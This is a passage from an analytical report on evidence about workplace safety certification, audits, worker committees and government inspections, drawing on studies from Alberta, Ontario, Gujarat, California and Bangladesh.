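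By this method, Responsible Care reduced accidents at member plants from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, from 2.25 to the members' actual rate of 1.59, a fall of about 29%.

The 69% is hard to believe. It implies that without the programme, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-member plants actually had. The researchers also estimated the effect on a narrower group of accidents, those involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes. For these, their model predicts 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, more than the 4.31 it predicts for accidents of all kinds. The narrower group cannot outnumber the total, so at least one of the predictions must be badly wrong.

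The main coefficient was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The instrument may also be imperfect, because a plant under strict pollution rules may get more attention from inspectors and its own engineers, which could prevent accidents whether or not the firm joins. The matching estimate is more plausible, though matching cannot account for a firm's unrecorded commitment to safety. The study is therefore some evidence that the programme helped in its early years, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

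### When outside certification became compulsory

For its first 17 years, Responsible Care did not require outside certification. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies the plants had promised to make public. Of these plants, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. From 2005 it required every member to have an outside body certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years. The system follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO 45001, so this change is the closest thing to a direct test of how certification affects serious accidents.

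*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after 2005, using 1,136 facilities. It found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Allowing for firms' decisions to join did not change the result.

An earlier version of the study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), includes too few accidents to show whether certification reduced them. Its 1,460 facilities had 150 accidents from 1995 to 2010. Members had 32 accidents in the ten years before compulsory certification and 23 in the six years after. This version estimates that certification raised a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 0.44 points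 to a rise of about 0.62. Members' average risk was 0.81% a year, so these results can't rule out that certification halved the risk or nearly doubled it.

The 2009 result is weak evidence that certification reduces accidents. Members had no accidents that year, and the effect of certification was statistically significant in two of the models, but the sample contained only about 426 member plants a year. By the rule of three, a year without accidents puts the upper bound on their risk at about 0.70%, barely below the usual 0.81%. Members also had no accidents in 2004, before they had to be certified.

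Li and colleagues also applied a method similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the later period and found no significant effect of Responsible Care itself. They suggest that the programme may have worked mainly for its early members, or that other chemical companies had caught up. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran may also have overestimated the original effect, in which case it declined less than the two results suggest.

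Government inspections were more clearly associated with safety. Each inspection two to five years earlier was associated with a fall of 0.63 percentage points in a plant's yearly accident risk, and larger fines in the previous year were also associated with fewer accidents. These figures probably overstate inspectors' effect, because accidents can prompt inspections, and a plant's record usually improves after a year with an accident whatever the inspector does.

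### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012 the Italian certification body RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000 after a local subcontractor audited the factory. SA8000 is a social standard published by Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, and covers child labour, wages and working hours as well as health and safety. About three weeks after the certification, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of whom were trapped inside by barred windows and locked exits.

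In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately over an extortion demand. No safety auditor could have been expected to predict the arson, but fires in clothing factories have many possible causes, and workers need a way out whatever the cause.

The case shows that a factory can be newly certified under a standard that covers fire safety and still be a place where hundreds of people cannot escape. No statistical study is needed to conclude that a certificate does not prove a building is safe. The case also raises the question of how the auditors could have missed or accepted such conditions.

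One terrible fire at a certified factory does not show whether certified factories burn more or less often than others. As an invented example, suppose 3,000 factories are certified and, without certification, one factory in 10,000 would have such a fire each year. If certification has no effect, a certified factory will burn about once every three years. If it halves the risk, one will burn about once every seven years. In both cases a certified factory will eventually have a terrible fire and newspapers will report it, but any fires that certification prevented will go unnoticed.

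A certificate only a few weeks old is a poor test of how a safety system performs after years of use. It is a better test of the audit, because an auditor can see bars on windows during a visit. Locked doors are easier to hide, since managers can unlock them for the auditor and lock them again afterwards.

Researchers could learn more by counting locked exits than by waiting for fires. Locked exits directly cause deaths in fires, unlike minor injuries such as cut fingers, and they may be common enough to study. If 20% of uncertified factories had a locked exit and certification cut that to 16%, unannounced visits to about 1,450 certified and 1,450 uncertified factories would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

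## What a certification audit can detect

A certification auditor usually comes on an agreed date, stays a few days, and has to judge a whole management system from a sample of records, rooms and conversations. A buyer can learn no more from the certificate than the auditor was able to find out. The auditor's task is harder than that of an inspector who arrives unannounced and tries every fire door, because the inspector gets a clear result for each door.

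### Sampling and evidence

Suppose a factory keeps a long log of machine-guard inspections, and 5% of the entries are missing. If an auditor checks n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

The chance is 40% with ten entries and 79% with 30. The auditor would have to check 59 entries to have a 95% chance, and the inspection log is only one of many records to review.

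The formula also assumes that the auditor can sample everything that matters. Allford points out that start-ups, shutdowns and shift staff are hard to cover during a visit, although start-ups and shutdowns are among the riskiest times at a plant. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a restart. If a refinery unit restarts on four days a year and an auditor is on site for three randomly chosen days, the auditor has about a 3% chance of seeing a restart.

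Allford also reports a survey of large multinational companies about their internal process safety audits. Most let the audit team decide which equipment to inspect and whom to interview, while some set a sampling plan in advance and the rest chose at random. An experienced auditor who is free to choose can go straight to where problems are most likely. But auditors also tend to look for faults they have found at other sites, and to notice what is loud, bright or recent. One company gave its sites only 24 hours' notice, which leaves little time to tidy up.

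Auditors often give documents the most weight as evidence. Comcare, an Australian government body that oversees work health and safety, publishes the *WHS self-insurer audit tool workbook* for employers that insure themselves. Under the workbook, an auditor may determine conformance by examining documents and records, while conversations and observation "can indicate" that people follow the system.

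Auditors' focus on documents is a problem where much of a firm's safety knowledge is unwritten. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, found that the companies in their case study managed safety largely through the experience of operational staff and had few formal procedures, while external auditors concentrated on formal documents and the higher levels of the organisation. An auditor who relies on documents could fail a crew that works safely from experience, or pass a crew that ignores an excellent manual.

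British investigators made a similar criticism after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot. According to Allford, they found that auditors had checked whether a safety system was in place, but not whether it was any good or whether anyone used it.

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) looked for criticisms of audits in 44 reports on major accidents. Investigators complained that auditors had misjudged how serious a threat was, let known problems get worse, or concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards. Some audits had "failed silently", meaning the auditors missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

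These reports can't show how often audits fail. An audit that led a company to replace a corroded pipe produces no accident report, and investigators know in hindsight which warning signs mattered. The study is more useful as a list of ways an audit can go wrong.

### Turning findings into a score

Comcare's auditors can rate each requirement as conformance, non-conformance, not applicable or not able to be verified. They can also record an "observation", which Comcare's *WHS self-insurer audit report template* describes as a one-off or minor deviation. The employer has to correct the deviation, but the requirement can still count as met, so someone who reads only the ratings will miss some of the faults the auditor found.

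A total score can hide a failure in a single element. In a hypothetical audit with ten equally weighted elements and a pass mark of 80%, a firm could score zero for emergency response, get full marks for everything else, and pass with 90%. A minimum mark for each element would prevent this, but a firm could still offset weak work on its worst hazard with good work on minor ones.

Allford writes that scoring audits often "attracts more heat than light" because companies tie personal and site rewards to the result. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching 90% has a reason to dispute each lost point and little reason to tell the auditor about a hazard nobody else has noticed.

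### Ontario's Workwell audits

If auditors measure something relevant to safety, firms with higher scores should go on to have fewer injuries. Robson and colleagues (2017) tested this with Ontario's Workwell programme, using audits of 1,240 firms from 2007 to 2010. The audit had 122 items grouped into 17 elements of safety management. The researchers first checked its internal consistency, which is how closely the items within an element agree with one another. For items that a firm either passes or fails, the usual measure is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient:

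KR-20 = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ variance of total scores).

Here k is the number of items and pᵢ is the share of firms that pass item i. If an element has seven items and half the firms pass each one, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. If passing one item were unrelated to passing another, the variance of the total scores would also be 1.75 and the coefficient would be 0. If every firm passed either all seven items or none, the variance would be 12.25 and the coefficient would be 1.

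Every Workwell element scored high, at 0.83 or above, and the items grouped much as the audit's designers had intended. But the scores generally did not predict the firms' later compensation claims. Robson and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat audit scores as leading indicators, or advance warnings of injuries, without supporting data.

The two results are compatible. Suppose seven items ask whether a firm's ladder policy is written, signed, dated, displayed, reviewed, filed and handed to new staff. A firm with a diligent administrator will pass all seven, and a firm without one may fail most. Scores on the items would correlate almost perfectly even if nobody in either firm used ladders safely.

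### Audit scores in Alberta

In Alberta, by contrast, firms with lower audit scores had more injuries. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, the report that found a 14% fall in lost-time injuries after COR certification, also compared certified firms with one another. It covers about 9,200 firms from 2006 to 2015. The table gives each score band's lost-time injury rate divided by the rate at firms that scored 100%, with 95% confidence intervals.

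| Audit score | Regular certificate | Small-employer certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | 1.16 (0.87–1.56) | 0.88 (0.72–1.07) |
| 90–94% | 1.30 (0.97–1.75) | 0.92 (0.76–1.13) |
| 85–89% | 1.28 (0.95–1.73) | 1.03 (0.85–1.27) |
| 80–84% | 1.43 (1.06–1.93) | 0.88 (0.67–1.16) |

Among firms with a regular certificate, those that barely passed had 43% more lost-time injuries than those with a perfect score. The intervals are wide in every band, probably because few regular audits gave exactly 100%, so the comparison group is small. For all disabling injuries, which include modified-duty cases, the gap between the top and bottom bands was only 23%. High-scoring firms may therefore have been better both at preventing injuries and at finding light work for injured employees.

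Audit scores at small employers had no visible relation to injuries. Part of the reason may be that almost half of these audits gave a score of 100%, and identical scores can't distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones. The other half were spread across the lower bands, so this doesn't fully explain the result. The upper end of the interval for the lowest band is 1.16, which is hard to reconcile with a gap as large as 43%.

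A more likely reason is that small employers assess themselves. A strict owner may give the firm 85% and a careless one 100%. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* concludes that the small-employer audit may not identify safer firms, and that an audit's validity may depend on who conducts it.

The report also describes a study by Hedlund (2014) of a South African scheme that rates firms from one to five stars. Firms with more stars had lower injury rates there too.

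### Why the two provinces differ

The order of events may account for much of the difference. Robson and colleagues tested whether scores predicted later claims. The Alberta researchers related a firm's score to its injury rate by year and mention no time lag, so some of the injuries may have happened before the audit. Those injuries could have lowered the score, because an auditor who reads many accident investigations may find more faults in the system or simply mark it more severely.

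An audit can also make its own scores less predictive by prompting firms to fix the problems it finds. A firm that scores 60% and then repairs everything on the auditor's list may have fewer injuries the next year than a complacent firm that scored 85%, even if both scores were accurate at the time of the audit.

The firms also differed. Ontario's insurer used Workwell largely to audit firms with poor claims records, while Alberta's firms had volunteered and passed. If most firms in a group have poor records, they may differ too little for scores to separate them. Some of the Ontario firms had also just had an unlucky year, so their claims would have fallen whatever the auditor found. However, the Alberta researchers dropped all scores below 80%, which should have made a relationship harder to find.

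The Ontario study was also much smaller. If its 1,240 firms averaged one claim each during the follow-up, for example, and researchers divided them into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15% or more. If claims clustered in a few firms, a difference would be even harder to detect. The gap between two halves is smaller than the gap between the best and worst firms, so researchers could have missed a relationship like Alberta's. Differences between periods seem less important because the Alberta data cover all the Workwell years.

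Within Alberta, the link between audit scores and injuries also varied by certifying association. Firms with lower scores had more injuries at the three largest associations, but there was no clear link at the trucking association. Trucking firms scoring 80–84% had 9% more lost-time injuries than those scoring 100%, but the interval, from 27% fewer to 63% more, is wide enough to include the pattern found elsewhere.

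Energy Safety Canada mainly certifies oil and gas firms. Among the firms it certified, those scoring 80–84% had 55% more lost-time injuries than those with perfect scores. But the researchers found no effect of its certification on injuries in any sector. Apparently, its auditors could tell safer firms from more dangerous ones but did not make either group safer. Such an audit would help a client choose a contractor but might not benefit the contractor's existing workers.

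### What corrective actions change

An audit can prevent an injury only if someone acts on its findings. Allford calls timely and effective follow-up the most problematic part of safety auditing. A paper by Gyenes describes an accident in which managers did nothing about findings that could have served as early warnings. It also describes an accident at a chemical plant where both internal and external auditors missed flaws in how the plant identified its hazards.

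Even when managers do follow up, they may change only the paperwork. *Audit masquerade*, another 2024 study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined the corrective actions that came out of safety audits. According to its subtitle, audits provide "comfort rather than treatment" for serious problems. In a podcast episode about the research, *Do audits improve the safety of work?*, Hutchinson described a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

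For example, an auditor might find that nobody has signed a forklift's daily inspection form. The firm reminds its drivers to sign, and the auditor closes the finding after seeing a month of signatures, but the forklift still has worn brakes. It would have been better to ask why the drivers didn't sign. If they had stopped inspecting the forklift because nobody repaired the faults they reported, the firm has a maintenance problem that the signatures will hide.

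A corrective action that only changes a document can still improve safety. A new maintenance schedule, for example, can get the brakes replaced. Auditors who check an organisation against a management system standard will also naturally ask for changes to that system. Counting the actions that concern documents therefore overstates the problem unless researchers also find out what happened on the shop floor afterwards.

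In *Twice as likely to die*, an article on auditing in New Zealand, Wassenaar (2024) blames part of the problem on generic audit criteria that don't match a firm's own risks. Drawing on Hutchinson and colleagues' study, Wassenaar recommends that auditors watch tasks and talk to groups of workers to compare written procedures with the work people actually do. Wassenaar also favours a series of audits on particular themes over a single general one. An audit devoted to forklifts, for example, is more likely to find faulty brakes.

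### Symbolic adoption

If auditors mostly see documents, a firm can get a certificate by producing documents while its daily work stays largely unchanged. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, or decoupling. It can happen without fraud, for example when a manager buys template procedures, means to put them into practice, and never finds the time.

A simple model shows when a real system is worth the expense. Let B be the yearly value of the certificate to the firm, K the extra cost of a working system over a paper one, and S the savings from having fewer injuries. Let q be the chance that an audit exposes a paper system and the firm loses its certificate. A firm that cares only about money will choose the working system if

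S + q × B > K.

Suppose the certificate brings in contracts worth $100,000 a year in profit, and a working system costs $60,000 more than a paper one but saves $30,000 in injury costs (S). The firm will build the working system only if q, the chance that auditors would catch a paper system, is above 30%. If q is 10%, the certificate adds only $10,000 to the firm's incentive to build a working system. Many managers also care about their workers, which has the same effect as a higher S.

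Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied the same problem in environmental management in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*. They compared plants certified to ISO 14001 and found that those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

Good implementation may partly reflect good managers, who would have cut pollution without a standard. The study still helps explain why the average effects of certification are often small. A 14% fall in lost-time injuries, as in Alberta, could mean that every certified firm improved by 14%, or that half improved by 28% and the others not at all. In the second case, a buyer who could tell the two kinds of firm apart would learn much more than they could from the certificate.

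### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may also see a problem and leave it out of the report. The audited firm is the auditor's customer and can hire another auditor next time. In Alberta, the certifying association reviews the external auditor's report. This review can find gaps in the report, but it can't detect a hazard the auditor left out, such as a locked exit.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which were randomly chosen to stay under the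 existing rules.

At the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

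Under the old rules, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another). This was a modest improvement, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants.

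Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so they clearly knew how to take an accurate reading. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together.

The results may not carry over fully to safety certificates. Gujarat's regulator received the audit reports and could punish or close a plant, while a firm that fails a voluntary safety audit loses only its certificate. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether managers listen to workers. Certification bodies could still apply the method to the more concrete parts of an audit by sending a second auditor within a few weeks to test the same machine guards, try the same exits and ask the same crew the same questions.

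*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines which auditors report more violations, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the audit team was less experienced or less trained, when the team was all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit.

These audits were not part of an experiment. Buyers may, for example, pay for audits at the factories that worry them most, and auditors would then find more violations there no matter who paid. Also, no one repeated the audits to establish the true number of violations. But the result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, and the others suggest changes that cost little, such as sending a different auditor each time and training the team better.

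Rotating auditors has a drawback, since an auditor who knows the plant may know where to look for problems. Allford sees the same trade-off in companies that send their own staff to audit sister sites. These auditors can recognise likely trouble spots, but they may identify too closely with the people they are auditing and share their blind spots. Wassenaar notes that in a small country it may be hard to find a qualified auditor who has never advised or audited the firm.

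### What managers gain from an audit

People who work with audits tend to defend them for more modest reasons than predicting injuries. In a survey described in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, most respondents thought audits offered more than a site's own supported self-assessment, because auditors probe further and uncover major hazards the site didn't know about. Respondents were more divided on whether there were too few success stories. About 30% agreed that an audit has failed if a major accident follows it.

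Outsiders are particularly useful for noticing what staff have stopped seeing. A crew that bypasses a broken alarm for a week may still be bypassing it two years later, and by then it seems normal. Allford lists such temporary arrangements among the things auditors can usefully identify, along with sites that reject ideas from elsewhere. Some new site managers now ask for an audit to learn what condition the plant was in when they took over.

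Some safety practitioners think critics expect the wrong thing from audits. In a forum discussion that Bateman started for the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, several argued that an audit checks compliance at one point in time, and that firms should rely on workers' reports for early warning of a disaster. One contributor from an Australian construction company described sites where crews had thought they couldn't change generic safety forms, then learned after internal audits that they could rewrite them to fit the job. A government inspector later watched one site for an hour, checked its documents and found nothing wrong. The contributor doubted that the site would have passed a year earlier. Another practitioner said that audits had not reduced injuries at all.

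An audit can also help before the auditor arrives. A scheduled audit gives a safety manager a reason to demand a new machine guard this month instead of next year, and the factory has to hold a management review it might otherwise have skipped. Such preparation may partly explain why the US manufacturers that Lo and colleagues studied improved before they were certified.

This benefit depends on what managers expect the auditor to check. If they expect the auditor to try the exits and talk to the night shift, they will unlock doors and fix what the night shift complains about. After a few visits from auditors who only read files, they will prepare the files instead. The auditor doesn't have to measure safety precisely for managers to prepare, just as students study for imperfect exams.

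## Which parts of a safety system are linked to fewer injuries

Managers preparing for an audit work on whatever they expect the auditor to check, so it matters which of those things prevent injuries. A safety management system includes hazard assessment, training, written procedures, worker committees and accident investigation, among other parts. An overall estimate, such as the 14% fall in lost-time injuries in Alberta, doesn't show which parts contributed to the fall. Some researchers have studied the parts separately, some with much stronger methods than others.

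The strongest evidence comes from experiments, in which a lottery or a similar process decides which workplaces get the measure. In a longitudinal study, researchers follow workplaces over time and compare those that adopted the measure with others. Most studies of certification are of this kind. A correlational study shows only that workplaces with more of something have fewer injuries.

| Part of the system | Best evidence | Result |
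|---|---|---|
| Machine guards and other engineering controls | Experimental and longitudinal | Larger reductions in injuries than other measures |
| Government inspections backed by penalties | Experimental | 3% fewer serious injuries in a lottery, 9% fewer injuries in a weaker design |
| Worker safety committees | Experimental for safety conditions, longitudinal for injuries | Slightly safer conditions, no overall effect on injuries detected |
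| Training, hazard correction and investigation | Longitudinal and correlational | Over 20% fewer injuries after inspectors cited firms for neglecting them |
| Written programmes and policies | Longitudinal and correlational | No effect detected |
| Simplified certificates for very small firms | Longitudinal | Little or no effect detected |

### Controlling the hazard itself

ISO 45001 requires firms to apply the hierarchy of controls, which ranks eliminating a hazard first and protective equipment last because the measures at the top depend least on people's behaviour.

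A roofer's safety harness, which is protective equipment, may protect better than a guardrail, which is an engineering control, and still rank below it, because

protection = effectiveness when in use × share of the time in use.

If a harness prevents 95% of fall injuries when clipped on, but workers clip it on only 70% of the time, it prevents about 67% of those injuries. A guardrail that prevents 90% does so on every shift, even when workers are in a hurry.

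The research broadly supports this ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reviewed 100 studies and found strong evidence that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, especially if they included engineering controls. Efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects, and the review found no effect from physical training for workers. Safety training was ineffective unless the employer combined it with other measures. The less effective programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury through general training, without addressing particular hazards.

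Only 16 of the 100 studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated about a third of all the studies as high quality. They last searched for studies in July 2015. They also found insufficient evidence for certification, so the review supports guardrails much more strongly than a standard that requires firms to consider them. A certified firm benefits from the hierarchy only if the hierarchy changes what the firm buys and builds. Hutchinson and colleagues found that many corrective actions after audits change documents instead.

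### Audit elements in British Columbia and Ontario

The British Columbia Construction Safety Alliance, which certifies firms under COR, audits firms' safety systems and marks each of 14 elements separately. McLeod's research group compared these marks with injury rates. The table, from McLeod's 2019 presentation, shows each element's share of the audit points and how much higher injury rates were at the firms that scored lowest on it. A negative number means those firms had lower injury rates.

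| Audit element | Share of points | Serious injuries | Short-term disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations and reporting | 9% | +53% | +51% |
| Hazard assessment and control | 13% | +28% | +49% |
| Training and communication | 14% | +19% | +41% |
| Records and statistics | 6% | +23% | +29% |
| Emergency preparedness | 9% | +30% | +21% |
| Preventive maintenance | 4% | +18% | +20% |
| Inspections | 9% | +10% | +19% |
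| Legislation | 4% | +13% | +29% |
| Joint health and safety committee | 6% | +33% | −6% |
| Health and safety policy | 8% | +14% | +4% |
| Safe job procedures | 5% | +15% | +4% |
| Personal protective equipment | 6% | −10% | +13% |
| Company rules | 3% | −3% | +3% |
| Safe work practices | 5% | +4% | −7% |

Firms that investigated accidents badly had about 50% more injuries than other firms. Firms with a poor safety policy or poor company rules had nearly the same injury rates as everyone else. According to Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'*, most of the injury gap between high-scoring and low-scoring firms came from six elements: hazard assessment, training, inspections, investigations, emergency preparedness and records. The scoring does not follow this pattern closely. The two elements most strongly linked to fewer injuries, investigations and hazard assessment, carry 22% of the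 points, while the five with the weakest links carry 27%.

These are correlations. Accidents could partly cause poor audit results for investigations, since a firm with more accidents has more investigations for the auditor to criticise. Firms that investigate well may also have better managers in general. But a firm with good reporting should record more of its injuries, which would make the measured relationship weaker than the true one.

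The presentation gives no confidence intervals for the elements, and some of the figures look like noise. For example, firms with weak joint committees had 33% more serious injuries but 6% fewer short-term disability claims, and it is hard to see why a committee would reduce serious injuries but increase short-term claims.

Among construction firms, total scores from external audits were consistently related to injury rates. The relationship was much weaker for scores from internal audits, which fits the poor results of self-assessment in Alberta.

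Preliminary results from Ontario partly match those from British Columbia. ConstructConnect reported that McLeod told Ontario contractors that investigations, hazard assessment and control, and safe work practices and procedures were among the most significant elements. The first two were also the strongest predictors in British Columbia, but written practices and procedures were among the weakest. This may be partly because auditors there observe the workplace when they mark hazard control and investigations, but rely on documents and interviews for written procedures. The auditing method can't fully explain the difference, because auditors also mark training from documents and interviews, and training was among the best predictors.

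### California's prevention programme rule

California has required every employer to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program since 1991. The employer must write the programme down, tell workers about risks, survey the workplace regularly, correct the hazards it finds, train workers and investigate injuries. This is close to a compulsory safety management system, except that employers don't have to be certified.

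RAND, a non-profit research organisation, compared how injury rates changed after inspectors cited employers for breaking different parts of the rule (Medical Xpress, *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds*, 2012). When inspectors found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, the average injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. At a workplace with 100 employees, that is about one injury fewer a year. But inspectors cited these duties in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited the employer only for having no written programme. The lead author, John Mendeloff, told Insurance Journal (2012) that the written-programme provision, taken alone, did not distinguish safer firms from others.

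In a more detailed 2011 draft of the evaluation, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues reported that firms cited only under the general requirement for a written programme had better past records than firms with no violations. Most of these cited firms were small workplaces on their first inspection, where perhaps nobody had written a programme yet. The clearest result was for training. Firms that inspectors cited for poor training had worse records beforehand, and their injury rates fell by 44% afterwards.

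Part of that improvement may be injury rates returning to average after an unusually bad period. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because injuries also fell by 22% when inspections that no accident had prompted led to citations for specific duties. Inspectors who ask about training may also be more thorough about everything else, in which case some of the improvement attributed to training citations would come from the rest of the inspection.

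The 20% figure also depends on a single dataset, employers' injury logs, which came mostly from workplaces with more than 40 employees. When the researchers repeated the test with reports sent to the state's compensation system, they found no effect. That second test was weaker because many reports were missing, and employers faced no penalty for failing to send them.

RAND found no evidence that the rule had lowered California's statewide rate of workplace deaths. Weak enforcement is a plausible reason. California inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so an average employer could expect an inspection about once every 80 years, and the average penalty for having no written programme was $150. The share of first inspections that found violations was the same in 2007 as in 1993.

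Inspectors also often looked no further than the written prevention programme. RAND suggested that inspectors who find an unguarded machine should ask the manager why the programme hadn't dealt with it. The manager then has to fix the programme as well as the machine. Mendeloff and colleagues note that British inspectors already do something similar with the risk assessments that employers there must carry out.

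### Parts with no detected effect

A study can fail to detect an effect that exists. Showing that there is no effect would take a very narrow confidence interval around a ratio of 1, say from 0.98 to 1.02.

All the firms in the British Columbia study had passed their audits, so it compared better safety policies with worse ones rather than firms that had a policy with firms that didn't. Its figures therefore don't show that safety policies are useless. If nearly every firm scores well on an element, the comparison also depends on the few that score poorly. McLeod's slides show that scores varied much less on some elements than on others.

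In California, a firm cited for having no written programme could write one in an afternoon, and the study could not observe whether the firm changed anything else. It found only that making firms produce the document did not visibly reduce injuries. A document may still help a firm that uses it, because a supervisor can hardly train new staff in a procedure that nobody has written down.

The evidence that very small firms benefit little is more direct, because it comes from the matched study of Alberta's small-employer certificate. It is unclear whether the certificate or the size of the firm is responsible, because nearly all holders of the simplified certificate are small, and McLeod found that size and certificate type were related to the programme's effect in similar ways. A fuller system with an outside audit might work for these firms, or it might give them more paperwork than they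 can handle. Researchers could test this by offering the full audit free to a randomly chosen half of them.

### Worker committees

Bangladesh amended its labour law in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapse, to require safety committees of workers and managers in garment factories. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that only 210 of the 1,549 factories under the government's own supervision had formed a committee by mid-2017.

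The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing buyers that included Walmart and Target, decided to enforce the committee rule on its suppliers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, used this decision to run a field experiment in 84 factories, about 20% of which complied with the rule at the start. According to the 2020 working paper, Boudreau randomly chose 41 of them for enforcement first. Their committee members received a little training, and the Alliance then monitored the factories closely for compliance for six months. Enforcement at the other factories came later.

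Because the order was random, the keener managers were no more likely to go first, so any difference beyond chance must come from the enforcement.

Compliance rose significantly in the first group. Indicators of factory safety also improved, and Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* describes the improvement as small but statistically significant. A summary by Columbia Business School adds that the factories had no detectable loss of efficiency over the ten-month trial, which answers a common objection from suppliers.

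The experiment tested the committees and the monitoring together, so their effects cannot be separated. A manager who expects a visit from the buyer's staff next month may clear a blocked stairway even if no committee has asked for it. The outcomes were indicators of safety, and the trial was too short to show whether fewer workers were hurt over the following years. Still, it is the best evidence available that a participation requirement can change conditions in a factory when somebody with influence insists on it, in this case buyers who could take their orders elsewhere.

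An older programme in Pennsylvania offers an incentive with less supervision. Since 1994, the state has given firms a 5% discount on their workers' compensation premiums if they set up a certified safety committee of workers and managers. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) matched participating firms with similar firms outside the programme and found that injury rates fell no faster among the participants.

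The researchers also looked at an audited sample of participants and found that injury rates had dropped more at firms that followed the programme's rules than at those that didn't. The journal version, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010), links the training requirement for committee members to fewer injuries. The researchers think that committees probably prevent injuries but that too few firms had a working one to change the average.

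That reading is reasonable, but it rests on a much weaker comparison than the matched one. A firm that trains its committee without being checked is probably a conscientious employer in other ways too. The conclusion about the certificate is more secure. Firms collected the discount for having a committee, but many did not meet the requirements, and the programme as a whole had no visible effect on injuries.

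### Inspectors who can impose penalties

Unlike a certification auditor, a government inspector can fine an employer and order it to fix a hazard. The experiments on inspections therefore test enforcement rather than certification, but they do show how much an outside visit can achieve when there are legal consequences.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% further at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% further (8.3% to 51.3%). The inspected firms did not lose jobs or sales and were no more likely to close.

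Taken at face value, the two figures mean that the average cost per injury fell by about 18% (0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82). If inspected firms had merely discouraged small claims, that average would have risen. The intervals are wide, but the drop hints that the inspections prevented some of the worse accidents.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers took their injury figures from compensation claims because inspectors often order employers to improve their injury logs, which can raise the number of injuries reported. After the federal regulator fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor record keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. Levine also reported signs that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years.

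The study falls slightly short of a true experiment because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms to inspect. Instead, they built a comparison group matched on industry, region and size. Some of the comparison firms may have been drawn for inspection but never visited. CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's service for reviewing such research, therefore classes the design as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. CLEAR also notes that injury trends in the two groups were parallel before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

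The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by an actual lottery. The federal regulator ran a programme for the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, and in many cases chose at random which ones to inspect each year. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that led to days away from work over the year of the inspection and the next three. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

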